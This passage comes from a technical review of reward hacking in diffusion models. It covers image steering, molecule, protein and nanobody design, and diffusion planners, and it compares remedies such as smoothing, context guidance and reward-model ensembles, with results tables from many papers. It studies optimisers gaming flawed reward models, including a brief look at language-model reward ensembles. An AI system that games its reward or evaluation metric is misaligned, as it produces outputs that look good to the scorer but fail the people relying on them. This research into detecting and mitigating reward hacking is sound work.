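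Kim and colleagues argue that directions in the embedding space correspond to meanings, so the optimiser can't easily raise the score by adding meaningless patterns. They compared Null-TTA with direct noise optimisation and DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using PickScore as the reward and three other scorers as checks.

| Method | PickScore (optimised) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
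| Base model | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

Null-TTA had the highest score on all four measures, so its advantage here doesn't come from weaker optimisation. Sixteen people also ranked images from the three methods, for 800 evaluations in total. They put Null-TTA first 42.2% of the time, direct noise optimisation 30.9% and DAS 26.9%. They slightly preferred direct noise optimisation to DAS, whereas the ImageReward scores in the table would suggest the opposite.

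The embedding space does not prevent reward hacking by itself. With HPSv2 as the reward, the default settings gave an ImageReward score of 0.741. Reducing the penalty on the embedding to a fifth of its default cut this score to 0.303, below the base model's 0.332. The optimised HPSv2 score also fell slightly, from 0.346 to 0.340.

Null-TTA also failed when the reward favoured small JPEG files. The average file shrank from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89. Direct noise optimisation shrank the files further, to 30 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell to −1.54.

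Longer runs raised the HPSv2 score from 0.279 to 0.428, a gain about three times the gap between weak and strong image generators on the HPSv2 benchmark. Held-out scores fell slightly as optimisation became stronger, so much of the gain is unlikely to reflect better pictures.

### What each method constrains

| Method | What it adjusts | What it limits | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct noise optimisation | Noise at every step | Averages and covariances of the noise | Best-of-N, gradient guidance, fine-tuning |
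| MIRA | Noise at every step | Shrinkage of the score function along the path | Direct noise optimisation, ReNO, DAS, best-of-N, fine-tuning |
| Null-TTA | Empty-prompt embedding | Change in the embedding and in each denoising step | Direct noise optimisation, DAS, gradient guidance, fine-tuning |

Neither the MIRA paper nor the Null-TTA paper compares the two methods. Direct noise optimisation is a poor basis for comparing them indirectly, because its results vary so much between papers. With HPSv2 as the reward, it reached 0.324 in tests by Tang and colleagues, 0.287 in tests by Zhai and colleagues, and 0.375 in tests by Kim and colleagues.

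All three methods limit how far samples depart from the base model's usual behaviour, but none corrects the reward model, so a bias that shows up in ordinary-looking images can remain. None of the three papers measures the demographic drift that audits found under ReNO.

### Steering an image into another class

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tests gradient guidance with image categories because a classifier can judge whether a picture shows a lion, whereas human preferences are hard to check. The generator takes an ImageNet category as input, and the reward model scores the image against a text prompt that names a different category. For example, the generator is given the category "panda" while HPSv2 rewards a lion. The experiment covered 50 such pairs, ranging from similar to very different according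 to CLIP's text vectors.

For similar categories, guidance did change the animal. In the panda-to-lion case, a held-out classifier gave the result a 0.81 probability of being a lion. A panda generator hardly ever produces lions, so this image too is far from the base model's usual output. Leaving the base distribution is therefore a failure only if the user wants the original category rather than an image that matches the prompt.

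Beyond a certain text distance, guidance stopped producing the requested category, but the reward stayed high. These images scored 0.34 on HPSv2, close to the score when the prompt matched the generator's category. Two held-out classifiers gave the requested category a probability of about 0.14. ImageReward averaged −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matching categories. In DINOv2's feature space, the images lay far from both categories. The pattern was the same with PickScore as the reward.

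This is clear evidence of reward hacking in the narrow sense, since the match got a high HPSv2 score but failed the other checks. A user who saw only the HPSv2 score could not tell the successful cases from the failures. But the test is severe because the generator isn't given the prompt. An ordinary text-to-image model would also pull the image towards the prompt.

The paper also tests adding a validity term to the reward, so that guidance follows r + λπ. The term π is a classifier-based measure of how well the image keeps its class, and λ is its weight, not the reward strength used elsewhere. Raising λ preserves the class better but lowers the reward, which the paper presents as a trade-off and not a fix. The term also adds another network to the objective, and gradient guidance can exploit that network's errors too.

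The paper cautions that all four checks come from the same ecosystem of CLIP-style pretraining, so it treats them as proxies, not ground truth. If the checks share HPSv2's errors, they will tend to agree with it and miss some hacking. Their disagreement with HPSv2 on distant pairs is therefore informative, though the four results are not independent. Their agreement with it on a success such as the lion is weaker evidence, and human judgements would help most there. The experiment also used only one kind of generator.

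### Smoothing the reward model

If a gradient exploits narrow peaks in the reward, another remedy is to flatten the peaks. Kim and Sim define the sharpness of a reward model as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated negatively with held-out scores, at −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the adversarial explanation but doesn't prove it, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

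Their method replaces the reward with its lowest value nearby. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they take one step against the gradient:

r̃(x) = r(x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖)

The reward model needs no retraining. A high score now counts only if it stays high after a small change designed to lower it. This removes reward peaks narrower than about ρ, but broad errors remain because neighbouring images share them. For example, a reward model that overrates attractive faces will still do so after smoothing. The full method also perturbs the diffusion model's weights in the direction that lowers the reward.

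Kim and Sim tested this only in fine-tuning. AlignProp, which trains the generator using the reward's gradient, improved the most. The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts.

| Model | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |

Without smoothing, HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell. With smoothing, all three scores rose, and the optimised score rose most, so the method did more than weaken the optimisation. Gains for other fine-tuning methods were usually smaller. For ReFL, smoothing raised HPSv2.1 from 34.95 to 35.81 and ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.90. Smoothing also helped on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. A human study also favoured smoothing, but Kim and Sim say its 17 participants were too few for firm conclusions.

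Large gradients also occur during sampling, and *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) had to rescale them when steering a flow model. Rescaling and reward damping change the size of the reward's gradient but not its direction, whereas smoothing can change both. A guided sampler could use the image-space formula, but this would require an extra pass through the reward model. Perturbing the weights has no direct equivalent when the base model stays fixed, so the gains from fine-tuning may not fully carry over to sampling.

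## Tests on molecules, proteins and plans, where the true value can be checked

Most of the image experiments evaluated the final samples with another scorer or a small group of people. Molecules, proteins and robot plans allow a more direct check. After sampling, an experimenter can run a docking program on the molecule, carry out the plan in a simulator, or make the protein and measure how tightly it binds. Comparing the result with the reward model's prediction shows how accurate a high score was.

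### How close each check comes to the real property

The table ranks the checks roughly from most to least direct.

| Check | What it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator return | The exact reward of a simulated task, apart from random variation between runs | Differences between the simulator and a real robot |
| Laboratory assay | A measurement on the real molecule, such as its binding strength | Measurement error, and effects in a living body |
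| Electronic-structure calculation | An approximate solution of the molecule's physics | Errors of the approximation |
| Docking program | A rough estimate of how well a small molecule fits a protein's pocket | Much of what determines real binding |
| Structure predictor's confidence | A neural network's estimate of its own accuracy | Whether the protein binds or is stable |

A simulator is the best check on a plan's true value only when the task itself is simulated. For a real robot, a trial on the hardware would be a much better check.

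*Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) docks its molecules to the protein PARP1 because docking scores best separate known binders from other molecules on that protein. For protein design, the same paper uses pLDDT as a reward, which is a structure predictor's confidence in each part of its predicted structure. A high pLDDT suggests that the protein will fold as predicted, but it doesn't measure what the protein does.

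All the results for molecules and proteins below come from computer checks. When the reward model is a network trained to predict docking scores, running the docking program still gives the network's exact error. The program then has the same role as the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but this check can't detect the program's own errors in predicting binding.

### Predictors that steer towards false positives

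Chemists often have labels for only a small, unrepresentative sample of the molecules they could make. *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design* (Klarner, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) argues that a property predictor trained on such data can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar molecules. Guidance then leads to false positives, molecules with a high predicted value but a low true one.

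The predictor takes a noisy molecule as input and outputs a mean and a variance for the property. Ordinary training fits it only to noised copies of the labelled molecules, so its predictions for other molecules are almost unconstrained. Because the predictor's gradient guides every denoising step, its errors can build up over hundreds of steps.

Context-guided diffusion adds a penalty to the predictor's training and leaves the base model and the sampler as they were. It requires a context set of unlabelled molecules that covers a wider range than the labelled ones. Each training step then includes four extra operations:

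1. Draw a batch of context molecules and add noise to them.
2. Predict the mean and variance for each.
3. Compare the predicted means with the average training label, and the predicted variances with a fixed high value.
4. Add a penalty for the differences to the ordinary training loss.

If d is the list of differences for one batch, the penalty is

dᵀ · K⁻¹ · d, with K = σₜ · H · Hᵀ + τₜ · I

An untrained copy of the network computes each row of H, which is a numerical description of one molecule. The entries of H · Hᵀ are large for pairs of similar molecules. The settings σₜ and τₜ change with the noise level. The means and variances each have a penalty of this form.

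The matrix K makes the predictions smooth. Suppose two context molecules have the same description, of length 1, and σₜ = 1 and τₜ = 0.1. The penalty is 0.24 if the network predicts 0.5 above the average for both, but 5 if it predicts 0.5 above for one and 0.5 below for the other. The network can therefore still learn that a whole family of molecules is promising, but it is penalized heavily for sharp peaks within a family. At high noise levels, Klarner and colleagues raise τₜ and lower σₜ. With σₜ = 0.1 and τₜ = 1, the penalties for the same two cases are 0.42 and 0.50, so the penalty mainly pulls all predictions towards the average.

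Far from the labelled data, the predicted mean is nearly flat, so its gradient gives little guidance. If the guidance uses a Gaussian likelihood, the high variance weakens it further, because the likelihood's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance. The base model then determines most of each step. An uncertain molecule gets an average score, whereas risk-averse sampling would give it a low one.

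### Results for molecules, materials and antibodies

For the small-molecule test, Klarner and colleagues combined docking score, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis into one label for each of five target proteins. They trained the predictor only on the low-value molecules in a set of 250,000, so it had to extrapolate. The context set had 500,000 unlabelled molecules. Each run generated 3,000 molecules, which they docked and then filtered for novelty, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They reported the top 5% of the remaining docking scores.

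Context guidance consistently beat ordinary regularisation, an ensemble of predictors, and a predictor pretrained on the unlabelled molecules. On a scale where 1 is the best docking score in the held-out high-value set, it reached 0.66 for PARP1, 0.57 for 5HT1B and 0.48 for FA7. Docking programs tend to give large molecules better scores, but the trend held after Klarner and colleagues adjusted for size.

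The ensemble and the pretrained predictor were the most accurate on familiar molecules, but neither solved the extrapolation problem. The test measures the quality of the final molecules, not the gap between predicted and docked scores, so it doesn't show how many false positives the penalty prevented.

The materials test used flat molecules made of up to 11 fused benzene rings. Chemists have listed all molecules of this kind, so Klarner and colleagues could hold out a whole region containing the best ones. They aimed to minimise a combination of three electronic properties. Guidance was more effective with larger context batches. With 128 context molecules per batch, the average objective fell from 0.45 without guidance to 0.39 at a guidance scale of 2 and 0.34 at a scale of 4. With 8 per batch, it fell to 0.42 and 0.39 at the same scales.

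For antibodies, the sampler filled in the loops that bind to a target. Klarner and colleagues plotted the objective against "naturalness", the likelihood of the sequence under a protein language model, which is a proxy for whether a laboratory could make the protein. Standard predictors did well close to the training data, but further away, context guidance gave better objective values at the same naturalness.

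All these gains depend on a suitable context set. With a random 1% of the context molecules, the small-molecule results were no better than with ordinary regularisation. The 10% of the set most similar to the labelled data worked as well as the whole set. In the materials test, removing the most relevant context molecules greatly weakened the method. The user therefore needs unlabelled examples near the region of interest, which may not exist for a new kind of chemistry.

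### Correcting the molecule that the reward model scores

A sampler can also mislead a reward model by asking it to score unrealistic predictions. Partway through sampling, the prediction is an average, and an average of several molecules is usually not a molecule. Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct the predictions. Their method runs many particles together and repeats these operations at each denoising step:

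1. Predict the finished molecule for each particle.
2. Move the predictions towards molecules that the noisy states could really become, and away from one another.
3. Add noise to return the corrected molecules to the current noise level.
4. Predict the finished molecules again and follow the reward's gradient.

The correction to particle i in step 2 is

x̂ᵢ ← x̂ᵢ + (ε/N) · Σⱼ [k(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ) · gⱼ + ∇k(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ)]

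where ε is the step size, N is the number of particles, and k is near 1 for similar molecules and near 0 for very different ones. The last term, a gradient with respect to x̂ⱼ, pushes similar particles apart. The vector gⱼ estimates the direction in which a finished output becomes more probable, given the noisy state. By Bayes' rule, this direction is

∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) = s₀(x₀) + √aₜ · (xₜ − √aₜ · x₀) / (1 − aₜ)

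where s₀ is the score function at zero noise. Inserting Tweedie's prediction for x₀ turns the last term into −√aₜ · sₜ(xₜ). The existing diffusion network can compute both terms, so the correction needs no training.

Nguyen and colleagues also reduce the base model's influence on the sample, because they expect the best drug candidates to be molecules that model rarely generates. The reward model has little training data on such molecules, so this is a severe test.

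A generated molecule counted as a hit if it was new, drug-like and easy to synthesise, and its docking score was better than the median for known active molecules. The table gives the percentage of hits for four target proteins. MOOD is an earlier guided sampler built on the same base model.

| Method | Fa7 | 5ht1b | Jak2 | Parp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guidance | 0.37 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
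| MOOD | 0.73 | 18.67 | 9.20 | 7.02 |
| Guidance without correction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Guidance with noise added back, no Stein step | 0.96 | 21.72 | 8.72 | 7.93 |
| Full method | 1.16 | 22.69 | 9.17 | 8.78 |

On every protein, uncorrected guidance produced fewer hits than no guidance. The uncorrected run appears to have kept the weakened pull towards the base model, which may have contributed to the lower number of hits.

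The correction greatly improved the results, but most of the gain didn't require the particles to interact. Predicting the molecule and adding noise back, without step 2, gave 21.72% on 5ht1b. The full method's figures are for whichever number of particles worked best for each protein. With 1,024 particles, the full method reached 21.92% on 5ht1b, almost the same as without step 2. The correction nearly doubled the running time for molecules.

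For Jak2, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the predicted reward during sampling and compared it with the true reward. Without the correction, the predictions were highly unreliable, and the molecules were new but often neither drug-like nor easy to synthesise. With the correction, the predictions were more accurate, and more molecules were both drug-like and easy to synthesise. The reward model was the same in both runs, so much of the overestimation came from the states the sampler gave it to score. The sampler's error therefore made the reward model's error worse, though this was measured for one protein.

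### Particle steering of proteins

Protein designers often want to optimize a score that has no gradient. In *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman–Kac steering*, Hartman, Wallin and colleagues (2026) apply particle resampling to RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that generates protein backbones. A backbone has a shape but no amino-acid sequence, so computing its reward takes several steps. The denoising network predicts the finished backbone, a second network, ProteinMPNN, proposes a sequence for it, and the molecular modelling package PyRosetta places the side chains and relaxes the structure. PyRosetta then estimates the binding energy between the protein and its target, and this estimate is the reward.

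The reward is noisy because ProteinMPNN draws its sequences at random. Averaging over several sequences per particle gave better final rewards and hardly changed the variety of the designs. Starting the steering later also helped, probably because early predictions are too rough to score. Stronger steering usually reduced variety, but weighting particles by the change in reward preserved more variety than weighting them by the current, highest or cumulative reward.

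Hartman and colleagues checked their results with designability, the share of designs whose predicted structure agrees with the intended one. They first generated unsteered binders for five targets and found that better binding energy correlated with higher designability. Steering by binding energy then raised designability by 89.5%, nearly doubling it. The reward did not use structure prediction, so designability is a reasonable held-out check, but a lenient one. A design could differ from the intended structure by up to 5 ångströms, and the comparison covered only the designed protein, not its position on the target. Designability is known to correlate with success in the laboratory, but these gains are predictions.

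### One shared pool or separate budgets

A designer may also have to choose between several starting configurations. Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*, studied this choice for nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins with binding loops on a fixed scaffold. During sampling, they used ESMFold2 to score each particle by ipTM, a structure predictor's confidence in how two proteins fit together. For the final check, they designed eight new sequences per backbone and used a different predictor, AlphaFold2-Multimer.

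With one fixed scaffold per target, steering raised the share of backbones that passed the final check:

| Target | Pass rate, unsteered | Pass rate, steered | Passing designs per GPU-hour, unsteered | Passing designs per GPU-hour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 14.9% | 42.7% | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| IL-7Rα | 22.9% | 62.2% | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| BHRF1 | 9.7% | 20.2% | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The gain per GPU-hour is smaller because scoring particles during sampling takes extra computation. Most of the benefit still carried over from one predictor to the other, so ESMFold2's confidence was a useful reward for these scaffolds.

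Minot and colleagues then compared two ways of dividing the computation among six scaffolds for PD-L1. In the global pool, particles from all the scaffolds compete, and each particle's weight accumulates over successive scorings. If one scaffold's ipTM is always higher by δ, its particles' relative weight grows by a factor of exp(mδ/τ) after m scorings, where τ sets the strength of selection. The second method treats each scaffold as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model for dividing a budget among options of unknown value. It steers each scaffold separately, compares them after each round, and drops the worse half.

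In the global pool, 53% of the particles ended up on one scaffold that ESMFold2 scored highly. None of those designs passed the AlphaFold2-Multimer check, because the two predictors placed the nanobody differently on the target. Minot and colleagues call this reward hacking and say the bandit method reduces it.

The bandit method ranked the scaffolds by their AlphaFold2-Multimer scores, which were also used for the final check, while the global pool did not use these scores. The bandit method's advantage may come entirely from this second predictor, so the comparison doesn't show that separate budgets are safer by themselves. A fairer test would give both methods the same information and judge them with a third predictor or an assay.

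The global pool had the highest yield, even though it wasted more than half its particles. It raised the number of passing designs per GPU-hour from 2.21 to 10.81, almost a fivefold increase, while the bandit method reached 2.4 to 3.1 times the unsteered yield across the two targets tested. Reward hacking used up computing time but put no bad designs in the result, because the final check removed the false positives. Without that check, over half of the output would have been designs that fail the AlphaFold2-Multimer test.

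The two predictors were trained on many of the same known protein structures, so they can also be wrong in the same cases. Minot and colleagues acknowledge that a high ipTM does not guarantee binding or stability in the laboratory, and suggest steering with scores known to agree with experiments.

### Plans with overestimated value

A diffusion planner generates a plan, which is a sequence of future states for a robot or simulated agent, starting from its current state. In offline reinforcement learning, the planner learns from a fixed set of recordings, and so does a value function that predicts a plan's return, the total reward it will earn. In the most common form of best-of-N planning, the agent generates N plans, selects the one with the highest predicted return, takes its first step and then plans again.

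Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested over 6,000 models and found that this kind of selection generally beat gradient guidance. It also beat classifier-free guidance, in which the model takes the desired return as an input, except on a set of kitchen tasks. They suggest that selection works well when the recordings include many nearly optimal examples.

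Selection still favours plans whose value the model overestimates, and an agent selects a plan at every step. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but has an inflated value higher than that of any ordinary plan. An agent that selects from N = 50 plans at each step has a 39% chance of choosing such a plan at least once in 100 steps. With N = 500, the chance is 99%.

Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how N affects scores on D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks. The table gives average scores from the simulator, where 100 is roughly expert level.

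| Tasks | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (running and hopping) | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| AntMaze (walking through a maze) | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Maze2D (moving a point through a maze) | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 |

On Kitchen and AntMaze, the true return rose and then fell as the number of candidate plans grew, even though adding candidates cannot lower the highest predicted value. In one AntMaze task, the score dropped from 86.4 with five plans to 62.2 with 500, slightly below the 66.6 for a single unselected plan. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation, because the simulator defines the true reward. Ki and colleagues attribute the fall to out-of-distribution plans with inflated predicted values.

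Unrealistic plans don't always do harm. In a large maze that Ki and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, 500 candidates led to unrealistic plans, but the simulator score was 201.8, compared with 197.6 for 50 candidates. The agent takes only the first step before planning again, so an impossible later part of the plan may not matter. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) focuses on high-scoring plans whose first step the agent can't carry out, so it treats feasibility as a signal separate from value.

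Two more studies also give mixed results. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance on a puzzle task rose and then fell as N increased, and suggests the same cause. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), success on four simulated robot tasks generally increased with the number of candidate actions up to 32, the largest number tried, but improved little beyond 8. Ki and colleagues saw no decline on AntMaze even at 50 candidates, so a test that stops at 32 could easily miss a decline that starts later.

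Ki and colleagues' remedy, Prior Guidance, replaces selection with a learned distribution of starting noise. A small network takes the current state and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of each noise coordinate. It learns to raise the predicted value of the resulting plan while paying a penalty for departing from ordinary Gaussian noise. For one coordinate the penalty is a multiple of

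log s + (1 + μ²) / (2s²) − 1/2

The penalty is the KL divergence from ordinary noise to the learned distribution. With μ = 0, narrowing s to 0.1 gives a penalty of 47, compared with 1.8 for the reverse divergence. The learned noise therefore has to stay broad, which makes it hard to concentrate on a narrow region where the value function is wrong. A second value network predicts a plan's value directly from the noise, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through the denoising steps. The agent then needs only one plan per step.

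Prior Guidance scored 81.3 on Kitchen and 83.4 on AntMaze, above the baseline's average at every N in the table. On MuJoCo and Maze2D, it scored less than one point above the baseline at N = 500. The baseline is Ki and colleagues' own reimplementation of Lu and colleagues' planner. The original planner, with N = 50, scored 83.8 on Kitchen and 83.2 on AntMaze, roughly the same as Prior Guidance. On Kitchen at N = 50, the original and the reimplementation differ by nine points, which is more than Prior Guidance's advantage over the reimplementation. Ki and colleagues also tried six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 50, and a user without a simulator would need another way to choose among them.

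## Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and risk-averse sampling

Limiting how far a sampler moves, or how strongly it selects, does not correct the reward model's errors. Another approach is to score each output with several reward models, in the hope that if one scores an output too highly, the others won't. Disagreement between the models can also indicate that their scores are unreliable.

### Rules for combining scores

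Suppose four reward models use the same scale to score three images made from one prompt. The table shows the results of five rules for combining their scores. The spread is the standard deviation of an image's four scores, and a lower average rank is better.

| Image | Scores | Mean | Average rank | Minimum | Mean minus spread | Zero if spread exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 5, 5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 5 | 3.75 | 0 |
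| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 2 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 2 | 3.25 | 0 |

The mean selects image A because a single score of 10 outweighs three fives. Averaging works well if the models' errors mostly cancel and none is very large.

Rank averaging, which Ma and colleagues used to choose among FLUX.1 images, selects C because its one low score moves it down only two places. The rule suits cases where no single fault is disqualifying, but it needs a pool of candidates to rank and gives no gradient.

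Taking the minimum score selects B. This rule works if at least one model detects each serious flaw, but a single unjustified low score can cause a good image to be rejected. The models' scores also need a common zero, because Bradley–Terry training leaves each model's zero arbitrary. Without one, a model may score every image lower than the others do and so always set the minimum.

Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean also selects B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, uses this formula as the lower end of a confidence interval. The subtraction helps if the models disagree more where they are wrong. But the spread doesn't show whether an outlying score is too high or too low, so the subtraction also lowers the score of an image that one model underrates. Differences between the models' zero points would inflate the spread, so *RewardUQ*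 includes a training penalty that centres each model's scores on zero.

The last rule sets the reward to zero when the spread is too large. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (Gadot, Gal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a language model that writes workflows for generating images. The ensemble predicts the finished image's score from the prompt and the workflow, which saves the time needed to generate the image. When the finished images were scored with HPSv2, the full system beat a version without the cutoff in 55% of comparisons (± about 2 percentage points). The rule works only if zero is a poor score. ImageReward's scores can be negative, so setting the reward to zero would raise the scores of some bad images because the models disagreed about them.

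None of these rules helps with an image that all four models overrate by the same amount.

### Why agreement gives false assurance

How much an ensemble can help depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each of m reward models has error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is mv for the individual models plus m(m − 1)ρv for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the error variance of the mean score:

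v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With four models and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.7v. Adding more models of the same kind can never bring it below 0.6v.

The earlier example of independent error, where the true value and each model's error both have variance 1, shows what this means for best-of-100:

| Score used for selection | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.77 |
| Mean of four, ρ = 0.6 | 1.92 |
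| Mean of an unlimited number, ρ = 0.6 | 1.98 |
| Mean of four with independent errors | 2.24 |
| A perfect reward model | 2.51 |

The spread reflects only the part of the error that the models don't share. Its square averages (1 − ρ)v, or 0.4v in this case. A user who assumed that the four errors were independent would divide this by four and estimate the error variance of the mean as 0.1v, a seventh of the true value. As ρ approaches 1, the models approach perfect agreement, and the error variance of their mean rises toward v.

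If the errors are normal and all pairs are equally correlated, the spread of an output's scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean. The output chosen by best-of-100 then has an average score of 3.27 and a true value of 1.92, but its four scores differ no more than those of a random output. A fifth model with the same correlations would score the chosen output at 3.08 on average, so using it as a check would miss most of the overestimate.

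Penalizing disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can help only if the models disagree more on outputs where their errors are larger. This is plausible for images unlike the training data, where separately trained networks may extrapolate differently. It is much less likely when the errors come from a bias in the training data, such as the raters' preference for attractive faces, because every model learns the same bias.

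*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) studied reward model ensembles in language models, both for reinforcement learning and for choosing among finished answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

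*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, the ensemble still converges, but to the policy that is best for the biased mean reward.

For ensembles of image reward models, the comparison of pretraining runs suggests that PickScore and HPSv2 are a poor pair because they start from the same CLIP network, and that ImageReward or HPSv3 would add more variety.

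### Training on combined rewards

Most direct tests of combined rewards for images change the generator's weights. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising. They used HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, or both as the reward. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter version. Consistency measures how well the image matches the prompt.

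| Reward used in training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 and artefact detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Both and artefact detector | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Each reward lowered realism when used alone, but the two together raised all three ratings above those of the untrained model. Hong and colleagues nevertheless call the benefit partial. In their example images, colours were still oversaturated, and every reward, including the combined one, led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

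They then tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such an artefact. ImageReward was the most accurate of the eight existing scorers, at 0.68, followed by UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer, at 0.65. HPSv2 reached 0.53 and the LAION aesthetic predictor 0.42, which means the LAION predictor scored the damaged image higher in most pairs.

Some of the low figures come from insensitivity to artefacts. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of 202 pairs, and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. Averaging its scores with HPSv2's therefore adds little information about artefacts, even though the two models' errors differ in other ways.

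The artefact detector is a general vision-language model that answers a question about whether an image contains unintended artefacts. Hong and colleagues refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. The detector reached 0.80 on the 202 pairs, though this figure is too optimistic if some of the same images were used both to refine the question and to test the detector. Adding the detector to HPSv2 raised realism far more than adding Grounding DINO did, but made aesthetics somewhat worse. Adding a model that measures a missing quality can help more than adding another model of overall appeal.

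### Vetoes in the Arena study

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, had much more preference data, because some of them work for Arena, a site where people vote between images from unnamed models. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev on a sum of three rewards:

- a preference model trained on about 5 million Arena votes
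- the share of yes-or-no questions about the requested content that the image passes
- the share of questions about unwanted additions that it passes, used only when the prompt is strict about what the image should contain

When they audited 205 failures of the resulting model, they found two recurring faults. The model added garbled or unrequested text, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector question for each fault and trained a new model in which the detectors could veto the preference reward. If z is an image's preference score relative to the average of the training batch, the vetoed score is

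z − v · max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A flagged image thus loses any above-average preference score, but an image earns nothing extra for passing. The detectors apply only where the fault conflicts with the prompt, so a request for a photograph switches off the check for photographic style.

The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash compared images from the fine-tuned model with images from the original FLUX.2-dev. The table shows how often it chose the fine-tuned model's images when the preference reward was the Arena model and when it was PickScore.

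| Training reward | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| The same with a bonus for passing the detectors | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the weights from the models with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way. Adding the checklists made a large difference. The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, but they increased the share of wins due to clean text from 3% to 9%. Using the same detectors as a source of reward did serious damage. Ban and colleagues say they chose a veto because of the risk that a model will exploit any new target.

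Human votes on Arena support the combined reward. The rating of FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with preference and checklists, and to 1,202 with the averaged weights. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. The 12-point difference between the two fine-tuned versions is within the margin of error, and the model with vetoes was not publicly ranked on its own. The votes therefore don't show whether people noticed an improvement from the vetoes.

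In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also say that combining rewards only partly suppresses reward hacking. They blame the use of one target for all prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so a target that suits one prompt may be higher than any good image for another can score. Their method generates many images for each prompt and finds those that no other image beats on every reward. It then trains the model to move weaker images towards those scores. People preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons.

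They also count how often an image scores higher than the original model's image on every reward. With their method, this happened for 48% of images with two rewards and 17% with four. An average across the rewards would hide cases where one score rises while another falls. The count is still misleading if all the reward models share an error.

### Using these results without changing the weights

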